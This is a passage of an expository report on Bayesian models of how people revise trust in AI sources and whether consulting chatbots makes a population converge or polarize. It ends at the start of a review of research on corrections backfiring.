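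People who know how reliable a source is can reach agreement quickly. Suppose Ann starts with a probability of 0.7 that hospital funding will be cut, and Ben with 0.3. An AI system examines a new document every day and reports whether it points to a cut. Ann and Ben know that these reports are right 70% of the time, so each "cut" multiplies their odds of a cut by 7/3 and each "no cut" divides them by 7/3. After 100 reports, 70 of them "cut", their odds have grown by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion, and both are almost certain that funding will be cut.

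But Ann and Ben had to know what the reports mean. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz worked out how much of this knowledge people can lack and still come to agree.

### Harmless and harmful doubts

Ann and Ben will come to agree even if Ann is sure that the AI is right 60% of the time and Ben is sure that it is right 90% of the time. They will also agree if neither has any idea how accurate it is, as long as both are certain that it is right more than half the time. In the long run, they can then go with the majority of its reports.

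Doubt about whether the reports point the right way does much more damage to agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben think there is a 90% chance that the AI is right 70% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is right only 30% of the time. After a very long run, 70% of the reports have been "cut". Either the budget cuts hospital funding and the AI is right 70% of the time, or it doesn't and the AI is right 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the reports equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and further reports cannot raise it. Ann ends at 0.95 and Ben at 0.79. The ratio already reaches 8.9 after twenty reports, so later reports barely change their beliefs.

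If Ann and Ben also disagree about how likely the AI is to be anti-reliable, they can polarize permanently. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is right only 30% of the time. His ratio is then 0.4/0.6, and he ends at 0.22 while Ann ends at 0.95.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because their theorem is about predicting the data. Ann and Ben both expect 70% of future reports to be "cut", but they disagree about the hospitals.

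### When a tiny doubt is enough

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a very small doubt about the AI can cause a large disagreement. In their simplest example, each person is almost sure how accurate the signals are but allows a small chance that the signals mean nothing.

Suppose Ann starts with a credence of 2/3 and Ben with 1/3. Ann is 99% sure that the AI's accuracy is within half a percentage point of 75%, and Ben is 99% sure that it is within half a point of 73%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the reports are worthless, in which case any given frequency of "cut" is equally likely whether or not the budget cuts funding.

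If 75% of the reports are "cut", Ann and Ben are both above 0.99 after 100 reports, since Ben can easily attribute a two-point difference to chance. After 10,000 reports, chance is a poor explanation, and Ben has fallen to about 0.68. By 20,000 he is back at 0.33, because the only explanation he has left is that the reports are uninformative. Ann stays above 0.99 throughout.

If 73% of the reports had been "cut", Ben would have become certain and Ann would have returned to 2/3. Whatever the frequency of "cut" reports, they stay at least about a third apart in the long run. Both also predict this beforehand. Ann is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and Ben won't, and Ben is just as sure that he will and Ann won't.

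People do start to doubt a signal when they see too much of it, so Ben's behaviour is less perverse than it may look. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the measurements were faulty.

They prove that any model in which people know exactly what the signals mean can be disturbed in this way by an arbitrarily small doubt. But the theorem shows only that some such doubt exists, and whether people end up agreeing depends heavily on its shape. If they think large misjudgements of the AI's accuracy are extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, a surprising frequency of reports still convinces them and they eventually agree. If the distribution has fat tails, which make large misjudgements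 less improbable, they don't. Suppose Ann expects 80% accuracy and Ben 60%, both start with a probability of 0.5 for a cut, and the probability they give to other accuracies falls with the square of the distance from their best guess. If 80% of the reports are "cut", Ann becomes practically certain of a cut, while Ben never gets past 0.8. If they expected 75% and 73% instead, and 75% of the reports were "cut", Ben would get to 0.998. So in this smoother version, people who expect nearly the same accuracy end up nearly agreeing.

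This sort of fragility probably doesn't explain many real disagreements about AI. Ben would need about 55 years to read 20,000 reports at one a day, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. Doubt about whether the AI is anti-reliable seems a more practical worry, because it makes people stop learning within a few weeks.

### A verdict is also evidence about the AI

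In these examples, people learn about the AI from the overall pattern of its reports. They can also learn about it from a single report. If a chatbot tells you something you find absurd, you will probably trust it less.

The Bovens-Hartmann model, in which a source is either always right or answers at random, gives a simple rule for this. Let *c* be Ann's credence in what the AI reported, whether that was "true" or "false", and let *u* be the probability that an unreliable AI would have reported the same thing. A reliable AI gives that verdict only if it is correct, which Ann thinks has probability *c*. Bayes' rule then gives

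$$\text{new odds that the AI is reliable} = \frac{c}{u} \times \text{old odds}$$

which is the trust formula that Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) give in *Formal models of source reliability*, rewritten in odds. Ann's trust rises if she thought the verdict more likely to be correct than an unreliable AI was to give it, and falls if she thought it less likely.

Suppose the AI labels the hospital claim "false". Ann and Ben both have a trust of 0.5 and *u* is 0.5, so their credences move as in the earlier example of equal trust. Ann had given that verdict a 0.3 chance of being correct and Ben had given it 0.7, so Ann's odds that the AI is reliable are multiplied by 0.6 and Ben's by 1.4.

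| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the claim | 0.70 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 0.31 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0 → 0.21 |

So a single verdict has polarized them about the AI, even though it can't polarize them about the claim. This happens whenever *u* lies between their values of *c*.

Suppose the AI labels a second, unrelated budget claim "false", and Ann and Ben again start at 0.7 and 0.3. With their new levels of trust in the AI, Ann's belief in the claim falls to 0.51 and Ben's to 0.10, so this time the gap widens slightly. If the AI rejects ten such claims and nobody finds out which were true, Ann's trust in the AI falls below 0.01 and Ben's rises to 0.97. After an eleventh "false", from the same starting points, Ann's belief stays at 0.70 and Ben's falls to 0.01. Experience with the source has increased their disagreement, although both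 followed Bayes' rule at every step.

This depends on the verdicts going consistently against Ann. If the AI had labelled half the claims "true", both people's odds on its reliability would have fallen by the same 16% for each pair of verdicts (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84), and they would have become equally sceptical.

An AI that people suspect of a slant can gain trust from both sides by going against that slant. Suppose Ann and Ben both think an unreliable AI would label 95% of claims that embarrass the government "false". If the AI labels such a claim "false", both trust it less, because neither is 95% sure that the label is correct. If it labels the claim "true", Ann's odds that the AI is reliable rise by a factor of 0.7/0.05 = 14 and Ben's by a factor of 0.3/0.05 = 6.

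Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, develop a more general version, in which a source comes with a stated accuracy and people only partly believe the statement. Suppose one developer states that its chatbot answers "true" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Another states that its much more cautious chatbot answers "true" for 0.8% of true claims and 0.2% of false ones. Someone who fully believed both statements would give a "true" from either chatbot a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose Ann instead gives each statement a 10% chance of being worthless, in which case the chatbot answers "true" half the time whether or not the claim is true. Her ratio for the first chatbot is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. For the second it is 0.0572/0.0518, or about 1.1, because a "true" would be rare if the stated figures were right, so getting one gives her reason to think they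 are wrong.

Noor and Yang prove that this pattern follows if people drop the rule that only the ratio matters but keep the other standard properties of Bayesian updating. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in what they had been told about their information.

### Shortcuts in revising trust

Full joint updating is demanding. After the AI labels the claim false, Ann should lower both her credence in the claim and her trust in the AI. She should also remember that the two are now linked, so if the claim turns out to be true, the AI must be unreliable.

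A simpler method is to adjust trust by how expected each message was and then forget the link. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model works roughly this way. It lets the reader consider every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, but treats repeated reports as independent even when they come from the same source. An early misjudgement can then reinforce itself, because low trust leads Ann to discount the reports that might have corrected her, or even treat them as evidence for the opposite. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call some of the results for this model "disastrous".

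*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations of otherwise ideal reasoners to compare this expectation-based method with waiting to see whether the source turned out to be right. In some conditions, the reasoners reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging their evidence, while in others no strategy helped. The first finding fits the theorem about harmless doubts, under which someone who badly overrates a source still gets the right answer eventually, provided the source is better than chance.

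Another mistake is to use the same verdict twice. In *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) propose that people first judge an expert's credibility from what the expert says, then use that revised judgement to weigh the same statement. In the hospital example, Ann would first cut her trust from 0.5 to 0.38, then use the lower figure to weigh the "false" verdict. Her belief in the claim would end at 0.51 instead of 0.44, and Ben's at 0.10 instead of 0.13. The gap between them would therefore widen on the first claim, whereas joint updating would have narrowed it.

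Double use also makes the order of the evidence matter, which it doesn't under Bayes' rule. A working-paper version by Hsiaw and Cheng predicts that first impressions of an expert's credibility will last and that too little trust will be hard to correct. If that is right, someone whose first few exchanges with a chatbot went badly might stay suspicious of it long after a Bayesian would have started to trust it.

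### Do people revise trust from content?

Collins and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested this with short invented scenarios. In one, Michael, described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict, claimed that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants rated his reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading the claim.

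Claims that participants expected to be true raised the source's rating by about half a point in both versions of the experiment. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first version, which used mostly students and staff from Lund University. In the second, with 79 online workers, the drop was only 0.2 points, and it was unclear whether it was real. So people seem to rate a source higher when it tells them what they already believe, but the evidence that they rate it lower when it surprises them is weaker.

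A third experiment, with 416 participants, did not mention reliability. Participants read a person's expected or unexpected claim, then the same person's neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing, on a scale of 0 to 10, if the first claim had been expected. The same carry-over from one claim to the next made Ann and Ben drift apart, though the effect here is small and the participants had never met these sources before.

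Collins and colleagues also found that a claim became less convincing when it came from an unreliable source, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. They take this as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, which would make polarization over a single verdict much easier. But participants first rated the claim with no source attached, and may have assumed that a normally trustworthy person was making it. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict would then remove that support and lower their ratings, even if they thought his word was no evidence either way. Participants also rated how convincing the claim was, which is not quite the same as how probable they thought it was.

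### Testing a source against your own judgement

People can check a source against their own impressions. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot is right about the economy can think about prices and jobs in their own town. Over hundreds of topics, these checks ought to show which sources are any good, even if each impression is unreliable.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a slight bias in those impressions can ruin the test. In their model, people face a new question in each period and never learn the answer. They compare each source's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Accuracy here means the correlation between someone's reports or impressions and the truth, and bias means their correlation with what one political side would like to be true. In the basic version, people know how accurate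 their own reasoning is, and their trust in a source settles at

$$\text{trust} = \text{source's accuracy} + \frac{\text{own bias} \times \text{source's bias}}{\text{accuracy of own reasoning}}$$

Suppose Ann's impressions have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with her party's position. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 correlates with her impressions at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A partisan source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.7 with her party's position correlates with them at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.13. Ann knows her impressions are so poor that even a perfect source would correlate with them at only 0.2. She therefore divides each source's correlation by 0.2, and trusts the neutral source at 0.60 and the partisan one at 0.65.

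If Ben's impressions are equally poor and lean equally far the other way, he will trust Ann's partisan source at −0.05, so he will consider it very slightly anti-reliable. But he and Ann will agree about the neutral source. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement stays small when everyone follows a common unbiased source, but can become very large when heavily biased sources are available. Showing people a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because they judge all of them by the same faulty standard.

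Ann misplaces her trust as much because her reasoning is weak as because it is biased. If her impressions had an accuracy of 0.5 with the same bias of 0.1, she would trust the partisan source at only 0.44 and would prefer the neutral one. The mechanism should therefore be strongest on questions that people can barely judge for themselves, which are also the ones they are most likely to ask a chatbot. A chatbot slanted towards Ann's party could win her trust even if she tested it honestly for years.

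This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the biases and accuracies it depends on for real users of AI. It also assumes that people are certain, or nearly certain, that their own reasoning is unbiased. But Ann can't solve the problem by no longer trusting her own reasoning, because Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone with no trusted point of comparison could never tell whether a source was perfectly accurate, worthless or reporting the exact opposite of the truth.

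### Outcomes that both sides can check

Ann and Ben need a way to check the AI's reliability that doesn't depend on the AI or on their own opinions. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose results people can eventually compare with what happened.

Suppose Ann's trust in an AI is only 0.05 and Ben's is 0.5. This time a reliable AI is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one half the time. They test it on 20 claims, later learn the answers, and find that it got 18 right. Each correct answer multiplies their odds that the AI is reliable by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each error by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Ann's trust rises to 0.99 and Ben's to above 0.99. Their earlier beliefs about the 20 claims don't affect the result, because the calculation uses the known answers instead.

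Known outcomes also help Ann and Ben settle whether the AI is right 70% or 30% of the time, the doubt that stopped them from learning earlier. An AI that is right 70% of the time is about 770,000 times more likely to get 18 out of 20 right than one that is right 30% of the time. Once they have ruled out the 30% rate, the old convergence theorems apply again, and further reports on a disputed claim will bring their beliefs closer together.

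But the record has to be relevant to the claim in dispute. Ann might accept that the AI is excellent on football results and election dates and still think it is slanted on government spending. She would then learn little about the hospital claim from twenty checks on easy, neutral questions. To persuade her, the checks would have to be on similar political claims, which are usually the hardest to settle.

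Mathematics is the clearest case where people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. If an AI writes a proof for one of these programs, anyone can run the program to check it, even if the AI was biased or guessing. People still have to trust the program and check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but neither depends on their opinion of the AI.

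Political claims rarely come with this kind of check. Ann and Ben can look up how much the budget gives to rural hospitals, and an AI that misquotes the figure will lose both people's trust. They may still disagree about whether a rise smaller than inflation is a cut, or about what the hospitals would have received under another government. No later event will settle either question.

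## Does a population that consults AI converge or split?

So far Ann and Ben have dealt mostly with the AI itself. In a real population they also hear from friends, colleagues and strangers, who have consulted their own AI systems. Each person's conclusions become evidence for others, and some end up in the text that companies use to train the next AI. Such a population may converge or split, depending largely on whom people stop listening to.

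### Discounting people who disagree

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) presents a simple model of whether a community of scientists converges or splits. Its motivating case is chronic Lyme disease. Most doctors attribute the lingering symptoms to past damage or to other illnesses, while a minority think the infection persists and needs long courses of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients, but neither trusts the other's data.

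In the model, each scientist chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B on some patients, and the rest use A, which yields no new information. Everyone then sees all the results. If they take the results at face value, the group always reaches a consensus, usually on B. It sometimes settles on A, because no further evidence about B comes in once everyone has stopped trying it.

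O'Connor and Weatherall then make the scientists doubt results from people who disagree with them. Suppose Ann reports a result *E*. Let *P*(*E*) be the probability Ben gave to that result beforehand, *d* the distance between their credences, and *m* a number that sets how fast distrust grows with distance. Ben's confidence that *E* really happened is

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = 1 - \min(1,\, m d)\,\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr)$$

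and his new credence in B is a weighted average of what he would believe if *E* had happened and if it hadn't:

$$P_{\text{new}}(B) = P(B \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(B \mid \text{not } E)\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{new}}(E)\bigr)$$

The second formula is Jeffrey's rule, a standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. Ben fully believes the report when *d* is 0. When *md* reaches 1, the report does not change his belief, which happens at a distance of 0.5 if *m* is 2.

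Suppose *m* is 2, and B cures 60% of patients if it is the better treatment and 40% if it is the worse one. Ann's credence that B is better starts at 0.6, and Ben's starts at 0.2. Ann tries B on ten patients and cures seven, which raises her credence to 0.88. Ben would rise to 0.56 if he fully trusted her report, but he discounts it and rises only to 0.27. They are now 0.61 apart, so Ben will ignore whatever Ann finds next unless she loses confidence again. In O'Connor and Weatherall's own example, the doubter starts at 0.3, and the same result raises him to 0.45, which is close enough to Ann's credence that he still listens to her.

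O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20. Overall, 40% ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in a lasting split. They say not to take these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings chosen, and a single permanent dissenter is enough for a group to count as split. The effect of *m* is more informative. When *m* is 1, nobody ever stops listening completely and every group eventually agrees, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. When *m* is above 1, lasting splits appear, and as *m* rises they become more common and a larger share of people get stuck on the worse treatment. Distrust does harm here because the only people testing B are the ones the doubters ignore.

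A second version lets people move against the evidence. It replaces the first formula with

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = \max\bigl(1 - m d\,(1 - P(E)),\; 0\bigr)$$

so that beyond the limit Ben thinks a result *less* likely to have happened because Ann reported it. If Ann cured another seven patients out of ten, Ben would fall from 0.27 to 0.23. In this version the doubters end up below 0.01, where ignoring the evidence would have left them stranded at various low credences. Splits are slightly more common and more people end up wrong. Some of them are moderates whom other moderates could have persuaded, had the enthusiasts' reports not pushed them away.

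O'Connor and Weatherall call both outcomes polarization. In this report, the word covers only the outcome of the second version. In the first, the gap widens and then stops changing. In either version, a source whose views are closer to Ben's could still influence him, which is why they suggest a neutral panel to review the Lyme evidence. But if Ben responds to evidence by moving away from it, the panel also has to outweigh every report that pushes him the other way.

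Everyone in the model is honest, so distrust never helps. Real scientists have had to deal with dishonest sources such as tobacco companies, and O'Connor and Weatherall cite other simulations in which discounting suspicious evidence protects the group. The model's scientists also judge a colleague only by the colleague's current beliefs, not by a track record that both sides could check.

### How unrelated beliefs become linked

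People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that have nothing to do with it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend the model to two unrelated questions and measure distance across both:

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference on question 1})^2 + (\text{difference on question 2})^2}$$

Suppose Ann and Ben agree exactly about genetically modified crops but are at opposite extremes on vaccines. The distance between them is 1, so if *m* is 1 they ignore each other's evidence about crops too. Each learns about crops only from people who share their view of vaccines, so the two camps can reach different conclusions about crops.

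In the simulations, when a group that was already split on one question also split on a new one, the two splits lined up more closely than they would have if people had judged each question separately. Which camp took which view varied from run to run, so nothing about the first belief explained the second. The same pattern appeared when both beliefs formed at once, and more weakly with three beliefs. The alignment was strongest at moderate distrust, because very high distrust broke the group into four camps, one for each combination of views.

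In Danenberg's example, people linked two budget claims because a chatbot had told them that the claims went together. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents never receive evidence that links one topic to another. Their model shows that bundles of beliefs can be explained without a shared ideology, but it doesn't show that ideology plays no part. The result also depends on the distance rule, under which a chatbot that gives an answer Ben finds outrageous on immigration could lose its influence over him on hospital funding. If people instead judged each other by the belief they agreed on most, extra topics would give them more chances to find someone trustworthy on the other side.

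### What splits the groups in Laputa?

O'Connor and Weatherall build the distrust into their model as an assumption. Laputa, a simulation program that Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed at Lund University, derives it from Olsson's model, in which people revise their trust in a source according to how much they expected each message. The simulated people want to know whether a claim is true, and they can consult a private outside source or hear from one another. Every message is either "true" or "false". If a person thinks a source has probability *t* of being right, a "true" from that source multiplies the person's odds that the claim is true by *t*/(1 − *t*). Anyone whose *t* is below 0.5 therefore treats the source as anti-reliable, taking a "true" as evidence that the claim is false.

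Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, ran the program with groups of 50 and found that they almost always split. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) reports that they tried 285 kinds of group, and that all of them split to some degree, most as far as possible. Keeping trust fixed only slowed the splitting, and preventing people from repeating themselves without new information didn't stop it.

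Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that the Laputa program lacks a response to *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well you are reasoning. If someone as careful as you disagrees with you, you should trust your own inquiries less, but the simulated people in Laputa never do. Olsson replies that groups split even when nobody in them makes any inquiries, so trusting inquiries less could not have prevented those splits. His objection seems right about the remedy as Pallavicini and colleagues describe it. A broader version, in which disagreement makes people less sure of the claim itself, might survive the objection, but they did not work out a precise rule.

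Olsson's own explanation combines two features of the program. People judge a source by whether its messages match what they already believe, and they allow that it may be systematically wrong. In his example, Mary's credence in a claim starts at 0.75 and John's at 0.25, and a source keeps telling them the claim is true. Both think the source is probably no better than a coin toss, but might be somewhat better or worse. The first message doesn't change their credences, but it raises Mary's trust in the source, *t*, from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers John's to 0.49. The second message moves Mary's credence to 0.757 and John's to 0.243. By the twentieth, she is almost certain that the claim is true and he is almost certain that it is false.

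But a full application of Bayes' rule wouldn't move either of them. If *q* is the source's unknown accuracy, the likelihood ratio after *n* repetitions of "true" is

$$\frac{\text{average of } q^n}{\text{average of } (1-q)^n}$$

and this is exactly 1 for anyone who thinks the source equally likely to be good or bad by the same margin. Mary should stay at 0.75 and John at 0.25. They move in Laputa only because the program takes the shortcut described in the previous section, forgetting after every message that the claim and the source's reliability are linked.

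Olsson's case is stronger when people start with different opinions of the source. If Mary's *t* is 0.54 and John's is 0.46, even the full calculation moves them to about 0.96 and 0.04 after twenty messages. So careful reasoners can split too, as in the simpler models, but the shortcut probably helps explain why Laputa's groups split so easily.

Olsson also argues that a split can leave a group better informed on average. If the claim is true and Mary starts at 0.75 and John at 0.10, their average credence rises from 0.425 to 0.5 as they move to opposite extremes. Only Mary becomes more accurate, though, while John moves further from the truth. If they start at 0.90 and 0.25 instead, the average falls.

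### An AI that learns from its own users

None of these models contains an AI that learns from the people it informs. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add one to a standard model of social learning, in which people estimate a quantity and repeatedly average their estimates with those of the people they listen to. If $p_i$ is person *i*'s estimate and *a* is the AI's answer, then in each round

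$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t)$$

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, $\beta_i$ is how much person *i* relies on the AI, and $\alpha_i$ is how much person *i* counts in the AI's training data. The number *ρ* sets the speed of retraining. When *ρ* is low, the AI quickly adopts people's current views, and when *ρ* is high, it mostly keeps its earlier answer.

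As long as everyone is connected to everyone else, at least indirectly, all the estimates converge on a single number, so a lasting split is impossible. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this consensus with the plain average of what everyone knew at the start, and call the difference the *learning gap*.

Suppose two thirds of a population have information suggesting that a budget cuts hospital funding by 90 million dollars, and the other third have information suggesting no cut. The best estimate is then a cut of 60 million dollars. People are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The AI's training data represent both groups in proportion to their size, but the majority give its answers a weight of 0.1, while the minority give them a weight of 0.9.

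| | Final consensus (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Average of everyone's information | 60.0 |
| No AI | 68.3 |
| AI with fast retraining (*ρ* = 0.05) | 70.6 |
| AI with slow retraining (*ρ* = 0.95) | 62.4 |

Even without an AI, the majority have too much influence, because they mostly hear from each other and the minority hear a lot from them. If an AI retrains quickly, it learns from opinions that this process has already distorted, then passes them on to the minority, who rely on it most. If it retrains slowly, it stays closer to what people thought before they influenced one another.

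A developer won't know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask which training weights would improve on having no AI across a wide range of segregation levels and every pattern of reliance. They prove that a range of weights passes this test when *ρ* is above a threshold, but practically no choice of weights does when *ρ* is below it.

Slow retraining does not correct for bad weighting of the groups in the AI's training. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, supplies more than 80% of the training weight, and everyone relies on the AI equally, the consensus is always worse than without the AI, and segregation makes it even worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and doesn't help when they hardly mix at all. The model also leaves out the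 main drawback of slow retraining, because no new information arrives after the start and so the AI can't go out of date.

Acemoglu and colleagues instead favour local aggregators, such as local newspapers or specialised AI models. In their setup, two groups each have first-hand information about a different topic, and each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic. This improves the consensus on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing the pair with a single global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic, because no single set of training weights can favour both groups. The comparison helps the local aggregators by assuming that they learn from the right people and that those people rely on them most. In a political dispute, the two sides often disagree about who the right people are.

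### Shared errors and lasting splits

*Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, August 2026) presents a model without AI in which people can reach a wrong consensus or stay split, so the harm from each can be compared. It simulates 400 people in two communities, who choose 300 times between two options that give rewards at different rates. People learn from their own results and from other people's, and give more weight to choices that others make confidently. Their confidence depends on how strong the evidence felt and how quickly they decided, so they can be confident and wrong.

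The loss is the total expected payoff that people miss by not choosing the better option. In three illustrative runs with different settings, it was about 450 when both communities settled on the better option, 5,998 when they split, and 11,988 when both settled on the worse one. The split lost about half as much as agreement on the worse option only because one of the two equal communities still chose the better one.

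Learning from others cut the loss from about 7,400 to 450 at one setting, but raised it from about 4,800 to 12,000 at another, where people influenced each other more strongly. Under strong influence, a lot of contact between the communities tended to spread one community's mistake to the other, while very little contact tended to preserve the split. A chatbot that both communities consult would presumably act like extra contact, making a lasting split less likely and a shared mistake more likely.

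People also learn from one another how far to trust the AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. When they learned from their neighbours' experiences, their trust in the AI became much more alike, but an index of how often they accepted bad answers unchecked stayed at about 0.3. When people also became more likely to skip checks after seeing others skip them, the index rose to about 0.51. Contact with other users may therefore remove disagreement about the AI as a cause of the splits described in earlier sections, but people may come to agree on trusting it too much. In the simulation, making other people's checks visible reversed this.

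### The argument that chatbots bring people together

In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots draw people towards expert opinion, and the writer Dylan Matthews argues the same. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits Williams with the word "technocratising" for this effect. John Burn-Murdoch took up the idea in the *Financial Times* on March 28, writing that TikTok and the printing press let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television were expensive to enter and favoured elites and experts. He thinks chatbots belong with radio and television.

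Burn-Murdoch supported this with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Such surveys can show where the public stands on an issue and how users of different media compare, but not whether a chatbot changed anyone's views. People who use chatbots may already have been closer to expert opinion because of their age, education or interest in politics. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to consult the chatbot or not.

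The models support part of the argument, since a single verdict can't polarize people unless some of them think the source is anti-reliable, and chatbots from rival companies often make the same mistakes. But agreeing with experts brings people nearer the truth only when the experts are right and the chatbot reports them correctly. If the chatbot misreports them, the same convergence produces the shared error that was so harmful in Bontemps and Banerjee's simulations.

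### The argument that each side will get its own AI

Radio is an awkward precedent for Burn-Murdoch. A commenter on Language Log pointed out that American radio served niche audiences better than television did, partly because it was cheaper to produce. Training a leading AI model from scratch is extremely expensive, but adapting an existing one for a particular audience is not. People may also come to prefer an AI that shares their views after testing it honestly, as in Gentzkow and colleagues' model.

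Acemoglu and colleagues leave rival AIs to future research, but a second AI is easy to add to their equations. In this example, two groups are the same size, and people are again five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Everyone gives the AI a weight of one half, and *ρ* is 0.5. The table shows how much of the original difference between the groups remains after ten rounds.

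| AI | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One shared AI | practically 0% |
| Rival AIs, each with 60% of its training weight on its own side | 1% |
| Rival AIs, each with 75% on its own side | 6% |
| Rival AIs, each trained only on its own side | 38% |

The groups converge slightly faster with mildly partisan AIs than with no AI, because each AI still passes on a good deal of what the other side thinks. Only strongly one-sided AIs slow convergence much, and even they don't prevent it, because everyone still gives some weight to people in the other group.

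In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, that last assumption does not hold. If people stop listening to anyone whose views are too far from their own, a gap that would have closed slowly may never close. Rival AIs would therefore split a population permanently only if each side had its own favourite, the AIs gave very different answers to the same questions, and people stopped listening to the other side. Users of Grok and Perplexity already meet the first condition to some extent.

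## Do corrections backfire?

In some of the models described so far, such as Laputa and the second version of O'Connor and Weatherall's, people can move away from the evidence. If many real people behaved like this, every correct verdict from a fact-checker would make some readers more wrong. Researchers have looked for such people for about twenty years, mostly by giving everyone in an experiment a false claim and only some of them a correction.

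### Where the idea came from

The best-known evidence comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles that used text from real articles as far as possible. Each article contained a misleading statement by a politician. Some students, chosen at random, got a version with an extra paragraph correcting the statement.

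In the first experiment, 130 students read about a 2004 speech in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some also read a correction describing the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam hid or destroyed them just before US forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%.

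Nyhan and Reifler tested three more corrections on 197 students the following spring.

| Claim corrected | Group expected to resist | Effect on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| The same claim, in simpler words (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
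| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No clear change |

Two of the four corrections backfired. A fifth correction, of a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore about the war in Afghanistan, had no notable effect.

Both backfire results come from small samples. The rise on Iraq, based on 33 conservatives, amounts to four or five students answering differently, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 65 points. The tax result, based on 60 conservatives, is somewhat firmer.

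The wording of the Iraq question may also have mattered. A conservative who learned from the article that investigators had found no weapons, but still thought there had been some, would need an explanation, and the statement in the question supplied one. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the simpler question in 2006 may have given conservatives less opportunity to reason this way, though they also note that conservatives cared less about the war by then.

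Nyhan and Reifler did not think distrust of the media could explain the backfire. They argued that someone who simply distrusts a newspaper should ignore its correction, as the Bovens-Hartmann model also predicts, but the correction had strengthened these students' belief. Attributing the 2006 articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News made no detectable difference, although Nyhan and Reifler concede that changing the name at the top of the page may have been too subtle. They preferred to explain the backfire by motivated reasoning, in which people argue so hard against an unwelcome correction that they end up with more reasons for their belief in mind than they had at the start.

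### Looking for it again

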